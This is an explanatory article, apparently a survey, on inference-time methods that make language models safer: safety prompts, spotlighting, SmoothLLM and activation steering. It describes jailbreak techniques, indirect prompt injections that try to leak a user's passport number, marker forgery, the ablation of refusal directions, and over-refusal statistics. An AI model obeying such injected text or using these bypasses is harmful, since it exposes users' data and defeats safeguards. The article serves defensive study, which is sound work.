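# Inference-time interventions that suppress harmful AI outputs before generation

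## What is an inference-time intervention, and where in a language model can it act?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of stored numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed once the model is in use. Running a trained model is called inference. An inference-time intervention changes the text going into the model, the numbers the model computes along the way, or the scores it uses to pick the next word. It leaves the weights unchanged, so switching it off restores the original model.

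People use such interventions to adjust tone, reading level or factual accuracy. Safety researchers use them against harmful text, such as instructions for making a weapon. Most chat models have already been trained to refuse requests for such text, and an intervention supplements that training. Researchers hope to stop the model from writing the harmful answer at all, rather than hide the answer once it is written.

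### From a request to a token

When a user asks a chatbot how to pick a lock, the software first places the question after the system prompt, which contains the developer's instructions and is usually hidden from the user. It then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from the model's fixed vocabulary.

For every token the model looks up a list of numbers, a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this passage as a residual stream: one running vector per token, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of such models, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum, which in simplified notation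 is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the running vector after layer $\ell$. The term $a_\ell$ comes from attention, which carries information from one token's position to another's. The term $m_\ell$ comes from the multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately and often supplies factual knowledge. So $h_\ell$ is the token's original vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it. Real models also rescale the vector at each layer, which the formula leaves out.

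The numbers in that vector at a given layer are the token's activations. A small model may have a few hundred of them and a large one tens of thousands. As Elhage and colleagues point out, whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it. The same is true of a vector added from outside the model, so an addition at a middle layer is carried to all the layers above.

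After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, and after the lock-picking question the model gave "Sure" a logit of 2, "Sorry" a logit of 1 and "The" a logit of 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The software draws one token at random with those probabilities. About two-thirds of replies would open with "Sure", and the user would probably get some help with the lock, while about a quarter would open with "Sorry".

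Real models waver like this. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four fairly small open models 876 harmful requests, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before softmax. In the example, a temperature of 2 would lower the probability of "Sure" from 0.67 to 0.51 and raise that of "The" from 0.09 to 0.19. At temperature zero, the software always takes the top token, which is called greedy decoding. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests were refused on some runs and partly or fully answered on others. In the model Larsen examined most closely, requests for copyrighted text accounted for much of the wavering and requests about self-harm for hardly any, so the instability seems to occur mostly where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear.

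Once the software has drawn a token, it appends it to the text and the model computes the next set of logits, and so on until a special token marks the end of the answer. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, give the standard formula for the loop:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of an answer $y$ to an input $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the input and all earlier tokens. An opening "Sure" therefore affects the probability of every token after it.

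### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

The loop has two phases, which engineers treat differently. Li, Wang and Chen (2026) call them prefill and decode in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of how companies serve these models. During prefill, the model processes the prompt many tokens at a time, and every attention layer stores a pair of vectors for each token in a cache. During decode, the model processes one new token per step, reading the whole cache and adding the new token's vectors to it.

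By the end of prefill, before the user has seen any output, the activations already carry a lot of information about the coming reply. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activation at the last token of the prompt to estimate whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding, and tested it on seven open models. When the classifier was confident, they used its prediction instead of generating the first few words of a reply and checking whether those words looked like a refusal. The decisions were about as accurate. However, the classifier predicts the model's behaviour, not whether the request is harmful. If a cleverly worded request is going to get past the model's training, a good classifier should predict that the model will answer.

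"Before generation" can mean before the first word, when an intervention acts on the prompt or on the activations during prefill, or before each next word, when it acts at every step of decoding. The first few words get special attention because a refusal usually appears there. But an answer can start out harmless and turn harmful in its third paragraph, and only a method that is still running then has a chance of preventing that.

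### The three points of intervention

The earliest place to intervene is the input. A developer can add a safety instruction to the system prompt, put a reminder after the user's question, or include a few examples of harmful requests followed by refusals. Because the model generates each token based on the whole prompt, the added text keeps some influence until the end of the response. Anyone who can send the model text can do this without access to its internals.

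Software can also change the model's activations as it runs. It does this by altering the residual stream at a chosen layer, most often by adding a steering vector. This is a fixed list of numbers that pushes behaviour in a chosen direction. The software can intervene while the model reads the prompt (prefill), while it writes, or both. A change during prefill also alters the cache, because the layers above compute their cached vectors from the altered stream. The change therefore keeps affecting the answer after the software stops intervening.

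The last point where an intervention can act is the logits. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) intervene here, after the model has produced its scores and before softmax. In the lock-picking example, subtracting 2 from the logit of "Sure" changes the probabilities to about 0.21 for "Sure", 0.58 for "Sorry" and 0.21 for "The". The model does the same computation as before, and only the sampling of the next word changes. An and colleagues see this directness as the main advantage, because a prompt may have no effect, and changing the activations requires finding the right layer and may make the text less fluent. They tested their method on reading level, politeness and toxic language, which show up in individual words more readily than dangerous advice, which can begin with a harmless word such as "Sure".

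Si and colleagues sorted 27 published methods in a similar way, into input, internal and output levels. Their scheme is somewhat wider than the definition used here because it includes edits to the weights at the internal level and methods that rewrite a finished draft at the output level. They note that internal and output methods require access to the model's activations or logits. Outsiders have that access only when the model's weights are public, but the company that runs a closed model can use methods at any level.

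### Why intervene in a model that already refuses?

The obvious reason is that training misses cases. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes it as a type of direct prompting attack, meaning that it comes from the user rather than from, say, a web page the model reads. One well-known and very simple jailbreak ends a harmful request by telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's". In terms of the example, this amounts to raising a single logit, after which the loop generates the rest of the answer from that opening.

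Researchers mostly measure the problem by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful answer or action. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "judge" for whatever decides which attempts those are. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or another language model that labels each answer. The choice of judge can change the result. Larsen had two different models label the same answers from Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models in the study. The share of requests treated inconsistently was 32% by one model's labels and 27% by the other's.

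Jailbreaks still worked on large commercial models in 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports substantial attack success in preliminary runs against xAI's Grok 4.3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A check against 600 hand-labelled attempts found that the automated judge wrongly reported success in 4.6% of failed attempts against Gemini 3.1 Pro and in under 3% for every other model. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain the successes.

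Training also causes over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 models, reports over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70%. The correlation between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests was −0.03, so models that refused more harmless requests were apparently no less likely to comply with harmful ones.

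A developer could in principle fix both faults by retraining the model, but retraining takes data, computing power and time, and a newly discovered jailbreak keeps working in the meantime. Si and colleagues list the practical advantages of leaving the weights unchanged: a developer can deploy a new safeguard quickly, compare it with the old one on live traffic, log each version and withdraw it easily if it causes problems.

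According to *SafeRI* (2026), training encodes safety into a fixed set of parameters, and every user gets the same set. By contrast, many interventions have a strength, a number that the software can set for each user or session. A company using the same model for two products might want a high setting in a homework helper for children and a low one in a tool for security researchers.

In *CARE*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter chat model from the Qwen family and a version of it without safety training, which they also prompted to behave badly. At each step, they multiplied the second model's logits by a strength between 0 and 1 and subtracted the result from the first model's logits. As the strength rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful answers fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of answers that had needed no correction dropped from 64.5 to nearly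 zero. This is probably because the two models agree about almost every word on harmless text, so subtracting at full strength leaves nearly equal logits, and softmax then gives a close to random draw. Other methods do far less damage, but this result is a reason not to apply the same strength to every request.

### The boundary with retraining and with filters

The definition used here excludes anything that alters the model's stored weights, from a full training run to a small direct edit. Adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that developers train in advance and attach to the main model, are a less clear case. Si and colleagues exclude them because they study only methods that need no training. The definition used here includes them because software can turn an adapter on, off or partly on while the model runs, and the main model's weights never change.

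Filters differ from inference-time interventions. A common filter is a separate model, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard, that classifies a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) groups these classifiers with other defences that leave the main model's weights unchanged. But a filter that deletes a finished answer has no effect on how the model wrote it. In products that display words as the model produces them, such a filter also acts only after the answer has been shown. A classifier that reads only the request is more relevant here, because its result can determine whether an intervention switches on.

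CARE, the system Hu and colleagues built after the experiment with the dial, is a borderline case. It holds back the most recent 40 tokens from the user while a guard model checks the text so far. If the guard finds something unsafe, the software erases those tokens, rewinds the model's cache to the point before them and has the model write the passage again with an intervention switched on. The checking and erasing amount to a filter, since the model has already written the harmful words, but the rewriting is an inference-time intervention in the full sense. With the same subtraction at full strength, CARE reduced harmful answers to 4.57% and kept the overall quality score at about 50, whereas the always-on version had cut that score to 0.01.

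## How can changing the input make the answer safer?

The simplest change to a model's input is an extra instruction, such as a line in the system prompt telling the model to refuse dangerous requests. Other methods replace the written instruction with numbers learned through training, mark which parts of the input come from untrusted sources, or run the model on several altered copies of the request and compare the results.

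### Safety instructions and self-reminders

Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, placed safety text before and after the user's message. The opening lines told the model to be "a responsible ChatGPT" and to avoid harmful or misleading content, and a closing line repeated this. They borrowed the name "self-reminder" from psychology, where it means a cue people set up to keep themselves to an intention. Most jailbreaks of the time worked by role-play, and the reminder gives the model a competing role. Of the 58 jailbreak prompts tested, 57 gave the model a persona exempt from the usual rules.

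Xie and colleagues combined each jailbreak prompt with ten harmful instructions, such as writing a blackmail letter, and ran the resulting 580 attacks five times on four models. These were the average attack success rates:

| Model | Without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 67.2% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4 | 20.0% | 4.7% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 14.2% | 5.0% |
| Vicuna (13B) | 86.7% | 69.6% |

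The reminder helped Vicuna least, and Vicuna's developers had put little emphasis on safety training. This makes sense if the reminder mainly brings out behaviour the model has already learned in training, since telling a model to be responsible doesn't tell it which requests are dangerous.

The reminder adds 39 words to a message and needs no extra run of the model. ChatGPT's scores on twelve standard language tasks mostly stayed about the same. The largest drop, from 72.9% to 69.0%, came on a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With the reminder, the model may have chosen the cautious "neither" too often.

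All four models are now old, but researchers still use the method as a point of comparison. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) applies the 2023 wording, including the name "ChatGPT", to diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of generating them from left to right.

Newer measurements of over-refusal in models that read images vary. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used questions that are harmless with one picture and dangerous with another. Without a defence, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model handled 7.3% of the dangerous chat cases correctly. AdaShield-Adapt, a defence that chooses a stricter or looser safety prompt for each request, often did better on dangerous cases but refused many more harmless ones. Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the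 Refusal*, estimated that eight image-reading models refused 0.52% of harmless questions in a test where most set-ups included a safety prompt. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions, since Liu and colleagues used harmless requests that look risky, while Nutfullin and colleagues took theirs from a general benchmark.

### Why an instruction can lose its pull

An instruction at the top of a conversation affects a later token only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns the current token $t$ a weight for every token $j$ up to and including itself:

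$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

The model computes the query vector $q_t$ from the current token and the key vector $k_j$ from token $j$, and both vectors have $d$ entries. The head adds information from each token to the residual stream in proportion to that token's weight.

The multi-layer perceptron works on one position at a time, so it cannot compare words. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, therefore searched the attention heads for those that detect harmful requests. They compared pairs of prompts, such as one asking how to make a bomb and one asking how to make a model, and picked the heads that attended more strongly to the harmful word. A safety instruction also relies on attention, because later tokens must attend to it or to other tokens that have already picked up its content.

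The attention weights for each token add up to 1, so attention to the rest of the conversation leaves less for the instruction. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token instruction would get 10% of it in a conversation of 1,000 tokens and 1% in one of 10,000. Real heads are more selective, but the instruction still seems to weaken as the conversation grows.

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as an instruction to answer only in French, and at each round the researchers used a test question to check whether one of the copies still followed its prompt. Over 200 conversations, compliance fell clearly, and the tested copy even began to follow its partner's instruction. In a smaller Llama model,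 the share of one attention head's attention that went to the system prompt stayed nearly constant within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Li and colleagues note that the two declines occurred together, which does not prove that one caused the other.

Attention weights are also an unreliable guide to a prompt's influence, because some tokens attract a lot of attention but pass on little information. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured that influence in the residual stream instead. Small models read two different prompts, each followed by the same human-written text, and Xiang tracked how far apart their activations remained. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as $t^{-0.55}$ to $t^{-0.7}$, where $t$ is the number of tokens since the prompt. With an exponent of 0.6, the difference falls to about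 a quarter when $t$ grows tenfold. Artificially raising attention to an instruction made models follow it better, which supports a causal role for attention, but they also echoed the instruction in their answers.

In an ordinary conversation the decay may matter less than these figures suggest, because the model's earlier replies also reflect the instruction and stay in the context. At the tenth turn, for example, the model can still read a refusal from the second. It is also unclear how far compliance falls. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites work by Robinette and colleagues in which compliance fell with conversation length across several model architectures. *Drift No More?* (2025) instead describes drift as a bounded process that can settle at a stable level. Both could be right if compliance falls in the early turns and then levels off. Either way, a developer can repeat the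 instruction later in the conversation, though this uses more tokens.

### Prompts found by optimisation

A person who writes a safety instruction is guessing which words will work. A soft prompt replaces the guess with training. It is a short series of extra vectors $p_1, \dots, p_k$, placed among the token vectors that enter the first layer, and they do not have to match any word in the vocabulary. The developer collects requests $x_i$ with the desired replies $y_i$, which are refusals for harmful requests and normal answers for harmless ones, and looks for the vectors that make those replies most probable:

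$$\min_{p_1, \dots, p_k} \; -\sum_i \log P(y_i \mid p_1, \dots, p_k, x_i)$$

The model's weights stay frozen. At each training step, the software calculates how a small change in each number of the soft prompt would affect the total, then adjusts the numbers accordingly. If $k$ is 20 and the model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, the soft prompt has 81,920 numbers to train, compared with billions in the model. Once trained, it takes up 20 positions in the input, about as much as a sentence. Without the harmless examples, the easiest solution would be a prompt that makes the model refuse everything.

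Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) is similar to soft prompting but produces real tokens. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as also using gradients, in this case to search for a suffix that defends against jailbreaks. Anyone can paste such a suffix into a chat window, whereas a soft prompt only works for someone who can feed vectors directly into the model.

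A developer without access to gradients can use another model to search for a better reminder. Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write five new self-reminders, then used two components built on GPT-4, one to work out why a reminder failed and one to rewrite it. The feedback came from 370 training attacks, made from 37 jailbreak prompts and ten harmful instructions that did not appear in the test. All the reminders reduced attack success on ChatGPT, and the optimised one reduced it especially sharply. Because the training set was separate, the reminder cannot simply have been fitted to the test attacks, but both sets were public jailbreaks from the same period, so a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

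### Marking outside text as data

The attacker so far has been the user, but when a model reads emails or web pages, the attacker can be whoever wrote them. For example, a user asks for a summary of their inbox, and one of the emails tells the model to forward their passport number. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the email as a single sequence of tokens, with no reliable sign of where each token came from.

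Spotlighting marks the text of an outside document to help the model distinguish it from the user's instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions, each with a note in the system prompt that the model should not follow instructions in the marked text. Delimiting puts a symbol at the beginning and end of the document. Datamarking replaces the spaces between words with a symbol, so that "In this manner" becomes "In^this^manner". Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which a capable model can read without a decoder.

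The test at Microsoft used 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a hidden instruction to reply with only a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised them, roughly half or more of the attacks succeeded, and a plain warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to 0.0%. Datamarking did not lower scores on four standard language tasks. Encoding considerably hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance because the model made decoding mistakes, but it did not hurt GPT-4's on most tasks. Both methods also lengthen the input, and base64 alone adds a third to the number of characters.

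These results did not hold up against stronger attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested several defences on Google's Gemini 2.0. They used a malicious calendar entry to try to make the model copy the user's passport number to a place the attacker could read. Three automated methods generated the attacks, first against the undefended model and then against each defence. The table gives the success rate of the most effective method in each case.

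| Defence | Attacks built without the defence | Attacks built against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections, placed before the calendar entry | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the calendar entry | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning, placed after the calendar entry | 5.8% | 10.8% |

Tailoring helped individual attack methods more than the best-attack figures show. Against spotlighting, one method's success rate rose from 18.0% to 82.4% and another's from 13.0% to 64.8%. An older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, had looked much safer with spotlighting, as attacks succeeded 3% of the time or less. Part of that safety came from not answering, since the model returned an empty reply in 44% of cases under one of the three attack methods and 68% under another.

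Shi and colleagues attribute the warning's success mainly to its position after the untrusted text. That fits the attention account, since the warning is then close to the tokens the model is about to write. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because the wording differed too. The warning specifically told the model not to reveal private information, which was the information the attack was designed to extract. It could also stop a user who wants to share a passport number with a travel agent. In the self-reminder experiments on ChatGPT, text before the message worked better than text after it, so the best position may well depend on the model and on whether the attack comes from the user or from a document.

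### The shared channel

The main objection to all these instructions is that they reach the model through the same channel as the attack. An attacker can get around "ignore any commands in this document" by writing, inside the document, that it has ended and new commands follow.

Hines and colleagues compare this to old telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same wire as the conversation, so callers who learned to imitate the tones could make long-distance calls for free. Engineers eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but common language models have no equivalent. Hines and colleagues suggest changing the marker at random for every request, so that an attacker who has seen the system prompt still cannot forge it. Even then, the model may fail to treat marked text as data, so a persuasive attack can succeed without forging the marker.

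Defenders reply that a written instruction needs no access to the model's internals, so a small company renting a closed model can add one in an afternoon. An instruction can also help a model that has already been trained to resist attacks. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, but the strongest attack method still succeeded in 94.6% of the calendar cases. With the warning added, it succeeded in 6.2%. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning probably works better in this simple scenario, with one attack and one forbidden action, than it would in more complicated ones. The reply justifies using prompts as one layer of protection, but it doesn't answer the objection.

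### Altering the input and taking a vote

Another approach changes characters in the prompt at random instead of adding an instruction. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes such a defense against jailbreaks like GCG, an attack that uses a computer search to find a suffix of apparent gibberish that makes the model comply with a harmful request. Changing about a tenth of the suffix's characters at random was often enough to make the attack fail, but a person or a model can still read a request with a few typos in it.

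SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes $q$ per cent of the characters in each and has the model answer them all. A judge labels every answer as 1 if the jailbreak worked and 0 if it did not. The software then takes a vote:

$$V = 1 \;\text{ if }\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J(\text{answer}_j) > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{otherwise } V = 0$$

SmoothLLM shows the user a randomly chosen answer from those that agree with the majority vote. The model still writes the harmful answers in the minority, but nobody sees them, so SmoothLLM is partly a filter.

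The vote helps when most of the altered copies defeat the attack. If each copy has an 80% chance of doing so, a vote among ten copies raises the chance of a safe result to 99.4%. But if each copy has only a 30% chance, the vote lowers the chance of a safe result to 15%. Robey and colleagues used similar arithmetic to derive a guarantee, assuming that a suffix always fails once $k$ or more of its characters change. Real suffixes may not have such a sharp threshold, and *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) studies a probabilistic version of the guarantee.

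Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2. Using two copies with 10% of the characters swapped reduced these rates to 13.9% and 3.1%, and using eight or more brought both below 1%. The defence requires $N$ runs of the model for every request, including harmless ones, plus the judge. It also reduces accuracy. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. Robey and colleagues partly remedied this by using the altered copies only for the vote and answering the original prompt if the vote came out safe.

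SmoothLLM is weaker against jailbreaks in ordinary language, because a persuasive story still works with a few typos in it. On Vicuna and GPT-4, it only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that uses one model to write such prompts for another. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) changes the wording instead of the characters, but keeps the same sequence of altering, voting and answering. The Gemini results give some reason to doubt this approach, since a single paraphrase, without a vote, let through 95.2% of the best attacks designed to survive it. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds random noise to the input vectors and combines the copies token by token, so it loses the advantage of working without access to the model's internals.

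For models that read images, a defender can add random noise to the picture. If an attacker has adjusted the pixels in ways a person would hardly notice, the noise might disrupt that pattern while leaving the objects recognisable. Nutfullin and colleagues examined a simple version that makes five noisy copies, runs the model on each, and takes a majority vote. The noise typically changes each colour value by 25 on the 0–255 scale. The recorded scores cannot show whether this made the models safer, because the scoring relied on keywords and counted even an empty reply as safe.

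## How does steering a model's activations change what it says?

Steering adds a vector to the model's activations instead of relying on a safety instruction, which works only if the model attends to it and follows it. The simplest way to find such a vector is to subtract one average activation from another.

### Two averages and a subtraction

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. The developer runs it on some requests that it refuses and some that it answers, and records the activation at layer $\ell$ each time. Subtracting the average for the answered requests from the average for the refused ones gives the vector:

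$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\ell(x_i^{\text{refused}}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} h_\ell(x_j^{\text{answered}})$$

Researchers call this a difference in means. Anything the two sets have in common, such as being in English, adds the same amount to both averages and cancels out. The vector keeps whatever differs between the sets, which should be refusal and as little else as possible. If the refused requests are also longer, the vector will partly encode length.

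As *The Eiffel Tower Llama* explains, the software usually scales the vector to a length of 1 and multiplies it by a steering strength $\alpha$ before adding it:

$$\hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha \hat v$$

Real activations have thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same with two. If the average activation is (2, 4) for refused requests and (2, 0) for answered ones, the difference is (0, 4). Dividing by its length, 4, gives the unit direction (0, 1). A jailbreak with the activation (3, 1) is close to the average for answered requests. Adding the unit direction at strength 2 moves it to (3, 3), close to the average for refused ones. The first entry stays at 3 because the two averages have the same first entry.

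To see how this could change a word, imagine adding the vector after the last layer. The model computes each token's logit, roughly, as the dot product of the final activation and a fixed vector $u_t$ for that token. Steering therefore changes the logit by

$$u_t \cdot (h + \alpha \hat v) - u_t \cdot h = \alpha \, (u_t \cdot \hat v)$$

In the lock-picking example, the logits were 2 for "Sure", 1 for "Sorry" and 0 for "The". Suppose $u_t \cdot \hat v$ is −0.5 for "Sure", 1 for "Sorry" and 0 for "The". Steering at strength 2 changes the logits to 1, 3 and 0, which raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.24 to 0.84.

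In practice, the software adds the vector at a middle layer. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces how a vector that steers refusal affects the layers above. Steering worked almost entirely by changing the information that attention heads copy from earlier tokens, not the weights they give those tokens. Freezing all the attention weights reduced steering performance by only 8.83% across three model families. The vector still steered the model with up to 85–96% of its entries removed.

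The effect of a steering vector added at every token should also weaken less over a long conversation than the effect of a written instruction, but this needs to be tested.

### Layer, tokens and strength

The developer has to choose which layer to add the vector to. Early layers mostly handle the form of the text and later ones more of its meaning, so a very early layer may not yet represent harm. A vector added at a very late layer has little remaining computation to influence.

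Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared two ways of choosing which layers to steer. The first was to take the five layers where the difference in means was largest relative to the usual size of the activations, which they call recognition layers. The second was to take the five layers where copying in an activation from another prompt changed refusal most, which they call execution layers. They then steered models towards refusal on 250 jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak test set. In one version of Gemma-2-9B, steering at the recognition layers cut attack success by 18.8 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points at the execution layers. In a version of Qwen3-8B, the drops were 28.2 and 10.8 points.

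There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The residual stream tends to grow from layer to layer, so a steering vector of fixed size may be relatively weaker at the later execution layers. In Qwen3-8B, steering at the recognition layers also made accuracy on general-knowledge questions collapse, so some of the apparent safety gain could come from broken text, which a judge has no reason to label harmful. *Aggregate and conquer* (2025) computes a separate vector for every layer and adds them all, which avoids having to choose a layer.

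The next choice is which tokens to use. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, average the activations over all the tokens in a text and later add the vector at every position. Averaging uses more data, but it includes tokens that come before the harmful word, when the model has not yet processed the part that shows what the request is about. Recording only the last token of the prompt avoids this, because by then the model has processed the whole request. Howard and colleagues' refusal classifier uses that token for the same reason.

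Strength is the hardest setting to compare between studies because each study scales its vectors differently. To interpret a published strength, readers need to know the length of the vector it multiplies. In the two-dimensional example, a strength of 2 with the unit direction (0, 1) gives the same push as a strength of 0.5 with the raw difference (0, 4).

A stronger push changes the activation's length as well as its direction. Moving (3, 1) to (3, 3) reduces its angle to the refusal direction from about 72 degrees to 45 and lengthens it from 3.2 to 4.2. According to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering*, steering methods differ mainly in how they combine these two effects. A post on the same work, *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering Through Angle*, explains that some newer methods only rotate the activation because of concern that added length may take it outside the model's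 normal range and make the text worse. Rotation did better than addition on several benchmarks, but according to the post, the earlier studies had not properly tested whether keeping the length exactly constant was the reason.

Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studied the steering of single neurons and describes a window between the strength that triggers a behaviour and the strength at which the output collapses. For some behaviours, the output may collapse before the behaviour appears, so no strength gives coherent control.

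### From truthfulness to refusal

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) traces steering vectors and related ideas to three groups, led by Turner, Zou and Liu. Kenneth Li and colleagues' Inference-Time Intervention (2023) applied a similar idea to attention heads to make a model's answers more truthful. They trained a small classifier on each head's output, kept the heads whose classifiers were most accurate and shifted only those. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, give the shift for head $h$ in layer $\ell$ as

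$$\delta^{(\ell,h)} = \alpha \cdot \sigma^{(\ell,h)} \cdot v^{(\ell,h)}$$

Here $v^{(\ell,h)}$ is the head's difference in means and $\sigma^{(\ell,h)}$ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, so a head whose activations vary more there gets a larger shift.

Contrastive activation addition, from Rimsky and colleagues, made the two sets of examples more alike. Each example is a question with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the unwanted behaviour. The two examples in a pair differ only in the letter chosen, so subtracting one's activations from the other's cancels nearly everything about the question. The disadvantage is that the resulting vector comes from multiple-choice questions but has to work on ordinary conversation.

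Arditi and colleagues (2024) applied the difference in means to refusal, and other researchers now call the resulting vector the refusal direction. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) recounts that removing such directions from a model's activations can disable its refusals, which is evidence that they help cause refusals. The paper provides further evidence by strengthening the direction, which made models refuse more harmful requests, as judged by Llama Guard 3, while keeping their scores on standard tests. It does this by permanently editing the weights, so the method is not an inference-time intervention as defined here.

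Nguyen and colleagues cite several later studies that found more than one direction for refusal, including work in which models represented the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. In that case, the difference in means summarizes several things that usually occur together. A jailbreak that stops the model from refusing even though it still represents the harm might take a different vector to counter than one that hides the harm.

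The average difference can also be a poor summary of the individual pairs. If half the pairs in a data set differ by (0, 4) and the other half by (4, 0), the difference in means is (2, 2), which matches neither half. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that, with real activations, steering worked better when the pairs' differences pointed in similar directions and when the two sets of activations overlapped less. A developer can check both conditions before steering.

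### Steering selected attention heads

Instead of changing the whole residual stream, Wang and colleagues tried to steer only the attention heads that produce toxic language. They argue that a head whose output merely predicts toxicity, which is how Inference-Time Intervention selects heads, may have no part in causing it. They scored each head instead by the probability that its output is both necessary and sufficient for toxic text:

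$$\text{PNS} = P\big(Y(Z \neq z) \neq y,\; Y(Z = z) = y\big)$$

$Z$ is the head's output and $Y$ is whether the text is toxic. The score is high if the text would be toxic with that output and not without it. Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so Wang and colleagues estimated a lower bound on the score from ordinary data. They used a second network to account for influences the heads share, such as the topic of the prompt.

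The CausalDetox experiments used Llama-3-8B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B on three sets of toxic text, ToxiGen, Implicit Hate and ParaDetox. An automatic classifier scored the answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. For Llama-3-8B on ToxiGen, the average was 0.25 without steering, 0.21 with Inference-Time Intervention and 0.18 with CausalDetox, which steered 36 attention heads. CausalDetox had the lowest average in all twelve combinations of model and test set, but it never beat Inference-Time Intervention by more than 0.054, and the error ranges often overlapped.

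A small human evaluation ranked the methods in the same order. Two annotators rated 60 answers from each version of Llama-3-8B without knowing which method had produced them. The average toxicity was 0.240 without steering, 0.203 with Inference-Time Intervention and 0.184 with CausalDetox. With so few answers, the difference between the two methods is about one answer.

The experiments also show that steering too strongly degrades the text. With 72 heads steered in Llama-3-8B, raising the strength from 5 to 10 cut the toxicity score on ParaDetox from 0.32 to 0.01. But the fluency score fell from 1.28 to 0.45 on a three-point scale, and perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the original model, doubled. Toxicity was probably near zero largely because the text no longer made much sense.

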